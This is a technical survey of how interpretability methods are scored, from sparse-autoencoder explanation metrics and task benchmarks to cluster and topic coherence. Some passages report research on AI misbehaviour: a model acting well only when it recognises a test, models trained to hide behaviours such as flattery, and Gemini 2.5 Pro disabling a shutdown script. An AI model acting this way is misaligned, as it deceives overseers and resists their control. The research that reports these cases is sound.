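An explanation's score depends partly on which examples the explainer is given. One latent fires on "buffer" and similar words. Given only the strongest examples, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, and the scorer could tell firing from non-firing texts with 74% accuracy. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, the description also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and accuracy rose to 93%. For a latent that fires on descriptions of food, examples from the whole range led the explainer to write something vague about prepositions and articles. Accuracy was 54%, compared with 89% for a description based on the strongest examples. A low score can therefore mean that the explainer failed to describe a clear latent.

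### What each score measures

Simulation, the original score, asks the scorer to predict how strongly the latent fires on every token. If a is the true activation on a token and s is the simulated one, the score is their Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

The sums run over all tokens in all the test texts, and ā and s̄ are the averages. Suppose a latent fires only on the third word of a five-word text, with strength 6. A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 scores 0.97, since correlation ignores scale. A simulator that predicts 8 for the second word and 0 for the rest scores −0.25, even though it correctly predicts that the latent fires in this text. The test texts usually include both random texts and those on which the latent fires most strongly.

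Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this precision is unnecessary for sparse autoencoders. A latent is silent on nearly all tokens, so the main thing to predict is whether it fires at all. Their detection score treats the explanation as a rule for sorting texts. The scorer sees five texts at a time, in shuffled order, and answers 1 or 0 for each, depending on whether the description applies. The score is the balanced accuracy:

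balanced accuracy = ½ (share of firing texts accepted + share of non-firing texts rejected)

Fuzzing is the same test for individual tokens. The scorer is given texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the description fits all the marked tokens. These tokens fire the latent in the firing texts but not in the others. Some studies, such as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), use AUROC for both tests instead of balanced accuracy.

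Fuzzing, detection and simulation scores can differ sharply for the same explanation. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer described a latent, roughly, as verbs connecting a subject to further details about it, usually in formal writing. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because it fits the marked verbs well, but 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in all sorts of texts. Another latent fires on parts of web addresses. Its explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, which required the scorer to identify which part of the address fires the latent. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

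Purity is low when a latent fires strongly on unrelated concepts as well as the described one. To measure it, *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has a language model rate how clearly each text expresses the described concept, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (clearly). It discards the texts rated 1 and sorts the rest by how strongly the latent fires, strongest first. At each text that expresses the concept, it calculates the share of texts so far that express it, and purity is the average of these shares. If the concept is home runs and the five strongest texts are about a home run, a home run, tennis, a home run and cooking, the shares are 1, 1 and ¾, so purity is 0.92.

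The interpretability score in *SAEBench* is a variant of detection. Karvonen and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini explain 1,000 latents from each autoencoder and test each explanation on 14 texts. Ten are random, two are among the latent's strongest examples, and two come from its other examples, with stronger ones more likely to appear. The score is the share of correct answers. Since the latent should be inactive in the ten random texts, a scorer that always answers "no" gets about 71%.

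| Score | What the language model predicts or rates | Score without skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | activation on each token | 0 | $3,600 to $18,700 per 100,000 latents |
| Detection | whether the latent fires in a text | 0.5 | $588 per 100,000 latents |
| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens fit | 0.5 | $676 per 100,000 latents |
| Purity | how clearly a text expresses the concept | about the share of texts that express it | not reported |
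| *SAEBench* | which of 14 texts fire the latent | 0.71 for always "no" | 9 minutes per autoencoder |

Paulo and colleagues estimated the dollar figures for 100 test texts per latent, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about nine to twelve times as much. The lower figure for simulation applies to a shortcut that reads all the model's predictions at once. The shortcut requires probabilities for the tokens in the prompt, which the companies behind the best closed models did not provide.

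The values for no skill are valid only if the test texts alone do not reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked this with fuzzing data from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations and scores. For 500 latents from GPT-2, the non-firing texts averaged 3.6 marked tokens and the firing texts averaged 1.9. A rule that classified texts only by counting marks, using the known number in the non-firing texts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

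When Chen rebuilt the test so that both kinds of text had similar marks, the counting rule fell to 0.499 but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, which suggests that the model was not counting marks. Still, a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for an explanation if a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher. A useful control is to give the scorer an explanation that belongs to a different latent. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, random explanations had a median score of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing. In a simulation test that Chen built to avoid clues about where in a text the latent fires, a commercial model averaged 0.33 with the correct explanations and 0.01 with shuffled ones. These controls show that the scorer used the explanations, which supports the method's central claim.

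### How the non-firing texts set the score

Suppose a latent fires only on descriptions of home runs in baseball, and the explainer calls it "sports". The scorer follows this description perfectly, accepting every text about sports and rejecting every other text. About 2% of random texts are about sports, none of them about home runs. Here is the detection score for three choices of non-firing texts:

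| Non-firing texts | Firing texts accepted | Non-firing texts rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random texts | 100 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 0.99 |
| 50 random texts and 50 about other sports | 100 of 100 | 49 of 100 | 0.75 |
| 100 texts about other sports | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.50 |

Every row uses the same latent, explanation and scorer. The correct explanation, "home runs in baseball", would score 1.00 in every row, so random texts barely distinguish it from one that is far too broad.

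Random texts are nevertheless the usual choice. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect it to get worse as autoencoders grow and their latents become more specific. Most latents fire in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random text rarely resembles a firing one. If a latent fires on a word only in certain contexts, random texts may not contain the word, and the test can't show whether the explanation has the context right. They suggest taking non-firing texts from the examples of latents with similar decoder directions. They also cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations were not enough to tell such latents apart.

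Puri and colleagues found a real counterpart to the home-run latent. Their latent fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with two wins under her belt", but its explanation was only "belt". Purity was high, presumably because "belt" fitted the latent's strongest examples and few of the other sampled texts mentioned belts. The mistake did show up in another of their measures, clarity. For this measure, a language model writes new texts from the explanation, and a program checks whether the latent fires more strongly on them than on ordinary text. A model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't fire this latent.

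*From Input to Output* combines this idea with difficult non-firing texts. A language model writes one set of texts that should fire the latent if the explanation is right, and another set just outside the explanation's scope. Let A be the share of the first set that fires the latent and B the share of the second that does not. The score is their harmonic mean, 2AB/(A + B), which is low if either share is low. Suppose a latent fires only on home runs, but its explanation is "sports". The model writes ten texts about different sports, one of which describes a home run, and ten about board games. A is 0.1, B is 1, and the score is 0.18.

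The right choice of non-firing texts depends on how the explanation will be used. "Sports" may be enough for a researcher who wants a rough map of a model's topics, since it is true of every text that fires the latent, but someone who used the latent to detect sports would miss nearly all sports texts. Papers should at least report which non-firing texts they used, because an explanation can score 0.99 against random texts whether or not it suits the intended use.

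High simulation scores do not guarantee better explanations. Puri and colleagues took explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had optimised for simulation scores, and compared the top-scoring 10% with the whole sample. The top 10% did only slightly better on clarity and did worse on purity.

### Latents that miss similar texts

The explanation may also be right about the concept while the latent is unreliable. For example, a latent might fire on only half of all descriptions of home runs, with no difference between the halves that a reader could see. The explanation "home runs" would still pass detection, because the test rarely includes the descriptions on which the latent fails to fire. Its firing texts exclude them by definition, and its random texts hardly ever describe a home run.

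In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to its own examples. To estimate this for each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages in which the latent fires, asked for ten new ones with the same properties, and measured the share of the new passages in which it fired. They didn't use a written explanation, so an inaccurate one could not affect the result.

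The researchers' main test used an autoencoder with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. From a random sample of 10,000 latents, they kept the 2,061 that fired often enough to supply 15 examples and still fired on at least 90% of those examples once they were shortened. Most of these latents had high sensitivity. Of the 2,061, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 for interpretability by the *SAEBench* method, but 82 of those fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

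Most of the language model's new passages that failed to fire a latent were probably not poor imitations of its examples. Annotators compared 102 passages with a latent's examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to fire the latent as "indistinguishable" from its examples, close to the 83% for passages that did fire it. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated. However, the check was small, and one of the researchers helped with the annotation.

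Tian and colleagues write that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity". The 82 latents are about 6% of those with high scores, so "some" would be more accurate for this autoencoder. The share among all latents is unknown because the filters removed four out of five, and were more likely to remove rare latents and those that depend on a longer context.

Feature absorption is one known cause of poor sensitivity. If an autoencoder has a latent for words that start with S and another for a particular word such as "snake", it can use one fewer active latent on "snake" by not activating the first. Karvonen and colleagues say such a latent might fire on 95% of S words and fail on an arbitrary 5%. Absorption got worse with size in nearly all the designs they tested. Sensitivity also fell with size in the study by Tian and colleagues, from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 latents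 to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. In the *SAEBench* autoencoders, sensitivity fell as interpretability scores generally rose. A researcher who chose a size by interpretability score alone would therefore tend to pick latents that miss more of what they seem to represent.

### Effects on the model's output

All the scores so far test predictions about when a latent fires. They can't show what the latent does to the model, because a sparse autoencoder uses separate weights for the two. The encoder determines how strongly the latent fires on a given text, and the decoder direction d determines what the latent adds to the activations. If someone replaced d with a random direction, the latent would fire on the same texts and keep its detection, fuzzing, simulation and purity scores, but its effect on the next token would be completely different. Training links the encoder and decoder, since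 the decoder has to help rebuild the activations, but it doesn't guarantee that later layers use the direction in a way that matches the explanation.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron fires on all texts that mention the concept named in its explanation, and on no others. The second changed the neuron's activation to check whether the neuron carries that concept through the model's computation. Even for the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in, the first test found high error rates and the second found that the neurons had little or no causal effect.

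Some latents are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the texts in which such words are likely to come next share no simple pattern. To predict where this latent fires, a scorer would have to predict Gemma's next words.

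Their reply is a score for the output side. They let the model continue a text twice, once normally and once with the latent strengthened. A scorer then calculates how probable the explanation is after reading each continuation:

intervention score = average of log p(explanation | changed text) − average of log p(explanation | normal text)

If strengthening the latent makes the model write about honour and fame, the explanation "words associated with reputation" becomes more probable and the score is positive. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat the same word endlessly, which is easy to explain, so scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how much the probabilities of the next token change. Among the latents they tested, those with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores, so a poor fuzzing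 score doesn't prove that a latent can't be understood.

The faithfulness score of Puri and colleagues uses the same idea but counts texts. They set the latent to zero and then to several other levels, and at each level a language model judges what share of the continuations express the concept. If R₀ is the share at zero and R is the highest share at any other level, faithfulness is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), or 0 if R is below R₀. For example, if the share is 5% at zero and 24% at the best level, faithfulness is 0.19/0.95, or 0.2.

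For an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, Puri and colleagues' own explanations averaged 0.17 on faithfulness and 0.69 on purity. In a separate comparison, explanations based on the tokens that a latent's direction promotes scored higher on faithfulness than those based on firing examples (0.29 compared with 0.21), but lower on clarity (0.38 compared with 0.57). This is expected if inputs and effects need separate descriptions. The low faithfulness scores may also have other causes. Puri and colleagues did not check that the changed texts still made sense, and a latent that suppresses a concept will score badly however well the explanation describes it. *Circuit Insights* (2025) and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) have nevertheless adopted the faithfulness score, along with clarity and purity.

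*From Input to Output* compares two descriptions, one of inputs and one of effects, for each of 215 latents where an AI agent had found a good description of both. In 29.3% of cases the two descriptions expressed the same concept. In 63.7% they expressed different but related concepts, as with a latent that fires on "tourism" and makes "Malibu" and "Kauai" more likely. The remaining 7.0% had no clear connection, as with a latent that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". The size of the largest group depends on how finely one divides concepts, since tourism and tourist destinations could count as one topic. But someone who knew only the input description of the "progress" latent could not predict its effect.

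### Latents without a short description

Because the method scores an explanation, it can give a low score to a latent that people understand well but can't sum up in a sentence. Paulo and colleagues made this more likely by telling their explainer to write a short description and not to list possible interpretations. The latent for Arabic script rarely fires on the Arabic for "the", so its description needs an exception. Dense latents that track a text's main topic would need a description that changes from one document to the next.

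Tian and colleagues found the same limitation while designing their test. In early trials, adding an automatic explanation to a latent's examples made the language model's passages less likely to fire the latent. They think some of the explanations were too general. The examples evidently contained information that the explanations had lost. Puri and colleagues found that clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when they moved from an autoencoder with 16,000 latents to one with 65,000. They suspect that the larger autoencoder divides concepts so finely that the explainer cannot easily describe the differences.

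Longer explanations would help with some of these cases. Puri and colleagues allow a latent to respond to several unrelated things, as long as the explanation names them all. But without a length limit, an explanation could list every text on which the latent fires. It would score perfectly on those texts but wouldn't help the reader predict whether the latent fires on a new one. Paulo and colleagues think shorter explanations are generally more useful and plan to take length into account, but none of their scores does so yet.

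*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* questions whether ordinary language is a good medium for explanations at all, and *Semantic Regexes* replaces free text with a structured language for describing patterns. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test avoids the problem because it doesn't use explanations.

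## The case for judging methods by what they help people do

A latent can have an accurate explanation and still be useless. Researchers mostly want interpretability for a further purpose, such as making a model more honest, removing a bias or finding out whether it has a hidden goal. Those who hold the third view would score a method directly on how well it serves that purpose and compare it with simpler ways of doing the same thing.

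### Why the task should decide

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argues for judging methods by what they help people do in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. He worries that a finding about a network may be an illusion, or true but unimportant. As an example of an unimportant finding, he imagines a numerical fault that makes GPT-2's vector for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times too long. He argues that a finding is less likely to be illusory or unimportant if it lets researchers solve a problem that nobody else can solve.

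The goal has to make sense without any mention of interpretability. "Make this model more honest" qualifies, but "find a circuit for this behaviour" doesn't, because only an interpretability method could achieve it. The comparison also has to be fair, so a method that uses a model's activations and some data about honesty has to beat telling the model to be honest, showing it examples from the data, and training it on the data.

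Google DeepMind's interpretability team reaches a similar view from experience in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and thinks its progress was "much slower than it could have been" because it measured reconstruction and sparsity instead of success on tasks. The team could reduce reconstruction error, but it didn't know how small the error needed to be or what an autoencoder with a given error was good for.

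Their main example of useful work is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had a very incomplete understanding of the model and had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, but subtracting it partly repaired a test that people relied on.

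*SAEBench* is the standard collection of task tests for sparse autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues built it because they don't think the sparsity-reconstruction frontier is enough and want to measure "properties that practitioners actually care about". Three of its eight tests measure loss recovered, interpretability as scored by a language model, and feature absorption. A fourth, unlearning, sets chosen latents to negative values and checks whether the model forgets dangerous biology but still answers questions on other subjects. The others are sparse probing, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues don't combine the results into one score because users have different priorities.

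Their results were a reason to distrust the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction as a measure of quality. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features in nested groups, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other autoencoders but scored best on five of the eight metrics at ordinary levels of sparsity.

### Finding and removing known concepts

A linear probe is a simple classifier that answers a yes-or-no question from a weighted sum of numbers. In k-sparse probing, researchers use one to check whether a few of an autoencoder's latents capture a known concept. Suppose the concept is "this text is in French". A program averages each latent's activation over each text and finds the k latents whose averages differ most between French and other texts. It then trains a probe on those k latents and measures its accuracy on new texts. If one latent stands for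 French, the probe should be accurate with k = 1. A simple baseline is the same kind of probe trained on k of the model's own activation values.

*SAEBench* has 35 such questions, about professions, product reviews, human and programming languages, and news topics. Karvonen and colleagues call this test diagnostic, and tasks such as recognising French can be done without an autoencoder.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is closer to a practical problem. It is based on SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* for correcting a classifier that has learned the wrong cue. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic score. They train a probe to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe also picks up gender. They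 then find the latents that contribute most to a second probe, which detects gender, and set them to zero. Finally, they test the first probe on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses:

SCR score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a probe trained directly on profession reaches 90%, the score is 15/30, or 0.5. The score is high if the latents captured gender and little else.

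Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need biased data, so it works with any collection of texts sorted into classes. Researchers train one probe for each of five professions, set the latents that matter most to one of them to zero, and record how much accuracy all five probes lose. They repeat this for every profession:

TPP score = average loss of the targeted probe − average loss of the other probes

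If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2, the difference for dentists is 0.23. In both tests, Karvonen and colleagues focus on removing 20 latents at a time, which is few enough for a person to inspect. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that both scores fail basic checks.

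In the original SHIFT, a person looked at the latents that influenced the classifier and decided which had nothing to do with profession, so the method worked only if that person could understand them. The 2024 paper on concept erasure gave this job to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even after the researchers adjusted its prompt, its ratings agreed only moderately with their own on 60 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

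Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, and *SAEBench* omits the judge. The tests now take minutes, but they no longer require anyone to understand a latent. The gender probe that replaced the person also needs labelled examples of gender, which SHIFT was designed to do without.

### Changing what a model writes

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test whether a method can change one fact in a language model without changing related facts. They record the values of the latents that supposedly represent a city's continent while the model reads "Tokyo is a large city". They then give those latents the Tokyo values while the model reads "Paris is in the continent of". If the model answers "Asia", the latents carry the continent. They make the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French.

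The cause score is the share of trials in which the intended fact changes to Tokyo's, and the isolation score is the share in which other facts stay the same. The final score is their average. A swap that changes nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, while a swap that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect has the reverse. Both average 0.5, so a final score of 0.6 is only 0.1 better than either of these swaps. Huang and colleagues also warn that a model may not store two facts separately, in which case no method could reach 1.

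Steering tests use free text. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a model responds to ordinary instructions while a program pushes its activations towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the change for an autoencoder as

steered x = x + αmd

where d is the latent's direction, m is a scale such as its maximum activation, and α is the strength that the researcher chooses. A language model then rates the response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

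steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.5. If the model writes fluently about the bridge but ignores the instruction, the ratings are 2, 0 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.33, but their harmonic mean is 0, because 1/I grows without limit as the instruction rating I approaches 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by forcing the concept into every sentence at the expense of everything else. Wu and colleagues choose the best strength on five instructions per concept and report the score on five others. They score prompting and fine-tuning on the same scale, which shows whether working inside the model has any advantage.

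Auditing is the closest of these tests to what safety researchers want to do. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it when asked. They used two ways of teaching the behaviour and two of teaching concealment, which gave 56 models. An investigator agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool, such as a readout of the model's most active latents. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses, and another language model decided whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this 16 times per model with each tool, and also with chat alone, to measure how much the tool helped.

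No person takes part in running any of these tests:

| Test | Task | What selects the latents | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing | recognise a concept | difference in average activation | existing labels |
| SCR | remove a misleading cue | a probe for the cue | existing labels |
| TPP | disrupt one class only | a probe for the class | existing labels |
| RAVEL | change one fact only | a classifier or trained mask | known facts |
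| Steering | write about a concept | the latent's automatic label | a language model |
| Auditing | find a planted behaviour | the tool and the investigator agent | a language model |

These evaluations are all functionally-grounded on Doshi-Velez and Kim's scale, as reconstruction error is. "Use" is therefore a matter of degree. An investigator agent at least does a job that people might do themselves. Google DeepMind describes an earlier study in which researchers tried to find a model's hidden goal without being told what it was.

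### An early comparison with people

Researchers who explained image classifiers faced the same problem before sparse autoencoders became popular. They usually explained a classifier's answer with an attribution map, a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to that answer. Three common automatic scores used a hand-drawn box around the object to measure whether the hottest part of the map fell on it.

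Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared these scores with people's success on a task. They showed 320 people images with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was correct. Most participants also saw either a heatmap or three similar training images from the predicted class. A third of the test images had been altered to fool the classifier.

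On ImageNet, a collection of images of 1,000 kinds of objects and animals, people who saw only the classifier's confidence were right 72.4% of the time. Two kinds of attribution map raised this to 72.6% and 73.9%, and similar images raised it to 76.1%. Heatmaps that highlighted the main object without using the classifier did about as well as the attribution maps, at 72.1%. On images of 120 dog breeds, no explanation improved on the 61.7% people achieved with the confidence alone.

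The automatic scores were poor predictors of how accurately people judged the classifier's labels. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for one kind of map on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. People could often judge a label correctly even when the map missed the object. The true relation may be somewhat stronger, because this comparison used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and some images had answers from only a few people. Still, a map that covers the object well doesn't necessarily help people notice that the label is wrong.

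### What a task score can miss

The same study shows that a method can look harmful or helpful depending on the choice of task. Similar images reduced accuracy on dog breeds to 57.2% in the main test. But when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often such cases occur in the original dataset, similar images gave the best result of any method, 82.9%.

The set-up can also put a method at a disadvantage. *AxBench* takes its concepts from the automatic labels of latents, so a mislabelled latent may fail even if it would steer the model well towards a different concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that autoencoders come close to a fine-tuning method on this benchmark when researchers select and label the latents differently.

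A method may succeed for reasons unrelated to understanding. Samuel Marks suspects this of SHIFT, which he helped develop. He later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier on the rest works about as well. He worries that SHIFT might be only an elaborate way of deleting words, and will keep worrying until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion fails. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark of such statements and still miss strategic deception.

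In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that standard machine learning is better suited to problems that people can easily detect from a model's behaviour. By this reasoning, steering a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge is a poor test of interpretability, because anyone can tell from the text whether it worked. A better test is to find a behaviour that the model conceals.

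Tests that need labels also cover only concepts that somebody has already thought to label. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these are a small subset of the concepts in a language model. A latent for an unknown concept can't raise its autoencoder's score on such tests, even though finding unknown concepts may be what autoencoders do best. Google DeepMind's team credits autoencoders with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing.

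A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be used for, and that planning around uses steers people away from such discoveries. The team concedes that this might be true and wants some researchers to follow their curiosity, but it thinks too many already do. It recommends exploring for a limited time, about two weeks in its own case, and then looking for a task on which the discovery makes a difference. Letting researchers choose the task after the discovery seems reasonable for exploration, but it makes success weaker evidence, since they can pick a task on which the discovery is likely to help.

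The team also counts making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong as a task, so an explanation can be tested without a benchmark. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. If so, clearer instructions should stop the behaviour. They told the model that shutdown took absolute priority, and it then complied every time.

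## Do cluster quality scores agree with human readers?

People who cluster texts often have no task on which to test the result. They may be exploring a collection of documents, or searching records of AI agents for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet. They usually judge the clusters by a score computed from the clusters themselves. Researchers have compared such scores with human readers' judgements since 2009, mostly for topic models, and have usually found weak agreement.

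### How the scores work

The silhouette score measures whether an item lies closer to its own cluster than to any other. Let a be the item's average distance from the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, s is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so the item is well inside its cluster. Swapping the two values gives an s of −0.75, which means the item would probably fit better in the other cluster. A score near 0 means the item lies on the border between the two clusters.

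The score for a whole clustering is usually the average over all items, so large clusters dominate it. Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024), in *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, show this with four artificial clusters of 100 points each, two of which overlap. The average silhouette was 0.623. When they added 5,000 points to a well-separated cluster, the average rose by 41%, to about 0.88, although the overlapping clusters were no clearer than before. A score averaged within each cluster first, and then across clusters, hardly changed. This matters when looking for rare behaviour among mostly routine records, because the usual average mainly describes the routine cluster.

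Some indices measure either how spread out a cluster's members are or how far the cluster is from others, but not both. Cluster width is the standard deviation of the members' coordinates, averaged over all dimensions. Centroid distance is the distance from a cluster's centre to the nearest other centre.

Topic models have their own scores because a topic is a list of words. Coherence scores measure how often a topic's most probable words occur near each other in some large body of text, the reference corpus. The usual one is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two words w and v it is

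NPMI = ln[P(w, v) / (P(w) P(v))] / −ln P(w, v)

where P(w) is the share of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain w, and P(w, v) is the share that contain both words. Suppose "doctor" and "patient" each occur in 1% of these stretches. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.01%, and NPMI would be 0. If they occur together in 0.5%, it is ln 50 / −ln 0.005, or 0.74. If they never occur apart, it is 1. A topic's score is usually the average over all pairs of its top words. Another common score, C_V, builds on NPMI and normally counts words within 110 tokens of each other.

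### Tight clusters that group the wrong things

A silhouette needs distances, and distances between texts depend on the embedding, the list of numbers that a program assigns to each text. Take four texts, a short and a long one about football and a short and a long one about cooking. Suppose the embedding has one coordinate for length and one for subject, with the two lengths 3 units apart and the two subjects 1 unit apart. Every text then has the same a, b and silhouette:

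| Grouping | a | b | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| By length | 1 | 3.08 | 0.68 |
| By subject | 3 | 2.08 | −0.31 |

If the subjects were 3 units apart and the lengths 1, the two scores would swap, but the texts would be the same and most readers would sort them by subject in both cases. A high silhouette score shows that the clusters are compact in one embedding, under one distance measure, but that embedding may have spread the texts out by length, style or vocabulary.

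Researchers often choose the number of clusters that gives the highest silhouette. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried this on artificial data with three clusters of 100 points and one of 2,300. The usual average, computed on a random sample, peaked at the wrong number, while the average over clusters, computed on equal samples from each, peaked at the correct number, four. Real texts have no correct number of clusters, since one reader may want a single category for sport and another may want ten.

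Coherence scores don't use an embedding, but they depend on the reference corpus, the length of the text windows and the number of top words. Experiments are needed to show whether any of these choices gives a score that matches human judgement.

### A better fit and worse topics

Before coherence scores became common, researchers judged topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the words of unseen documents. Like reconstruction error for sparse autoencoders, it measures fit but does not measure whether people can interpret the model's parts. Chang and colleagues compared it with results from the intruder tests they had designed. They fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, for a total of 18 models. Eight people did each intruder task.

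The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, usually had the best likelihood. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it typically gave each word in an unseen document about 4% more probability than the standard model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). But it generally did worst in the tests with human readers. Across the fitted models, people tended to find fewer word intruders (words that do not belong to a topic) as likelihood rose. When people looked for a topic that did not belong to a document, their success fell as likelihood rose for the correlated topic model and stayed nearly constant for the other two models.

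One LDA topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

Chang and colleagues suggest that models with more topics make finer distinctions, which are less useful to people. They also note that the intruder in their test comes from another topic, which may be closely related in a model with correlated topics, making the intruder harder to spot. This may explain some of the correlated topic model's poor performance. Still, the results did not support the assumption that a better-fitting topic model is easier to read.

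### Coherence scores and differences people do not see

In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) report that other researchers later found a positive correlation between coherence scores and human judgements, particularly when they averaged the scores over all of a model's topics. Hoyle and colleagues say that NPMI then became the standard score and developers stopped asking people to judge topics. They surveyed 40 papers on neural topic models, a newer kind that uses neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had tested the claim with systematic human evaluation. Only 10 stated which reference corpus they had used.

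The evidence for NPMI came from older models, so Hoyle and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer ones. They trained LDA and two neural models on Wikipedia and on the *New York Times*, tried 164 settings for each, and kept the versions with the highest NPMI. At least 15 crowdworkers then judged each of the 50 topics per model by looking for an intruder and by rating the words on a three-point scale.

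A neural model called Dirichlet-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI, and LDA came second. On Wikipedia, the average over each topic's top five words was 0.256 for Dirichlet-VAE and 0.156 for LDA. People found more intruders in Dirichlet-VAE's topics but rated LDA's topics higher. All the averages were close, with 70% to 80% of intruders found and ratings between 2.5 and 2.8.

For individual topics, the Spearman correlation between the automatic scores and people's average judgements ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, compared with 0.75 between one person's scores and the average of everyone else's. The choice of reference corpus alone could make a large difference. For topics trained on Wikipedia, NPMI correlated with intruder accuracy at 0.39 when the word counts came from the training text, and at 0.17 when they came from a small held-out part of the text.

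Hoyle and colleagues tested whether automatic scores can be used to choose between two models, which might be possible even with a correlation of 0.4 because errors on single topics partly cancel out in an average. They drew two random sets of 50 topics from the 150 they had for each corpus, treated the sets as the output of competing models, and checked whether the automatic scores and the human scores each differed significantly between the sets. They repeated this 1,000 times. When the automatic score differed significantly, people's judgements did not differ meaningfully in 19% to 48% of cases, depending on the score, the reference corpus and the human test. The automatic scores also missed many differences that people saw. A significant gain in coherence reported in a paper could therefore easily be one that no reader would notice.

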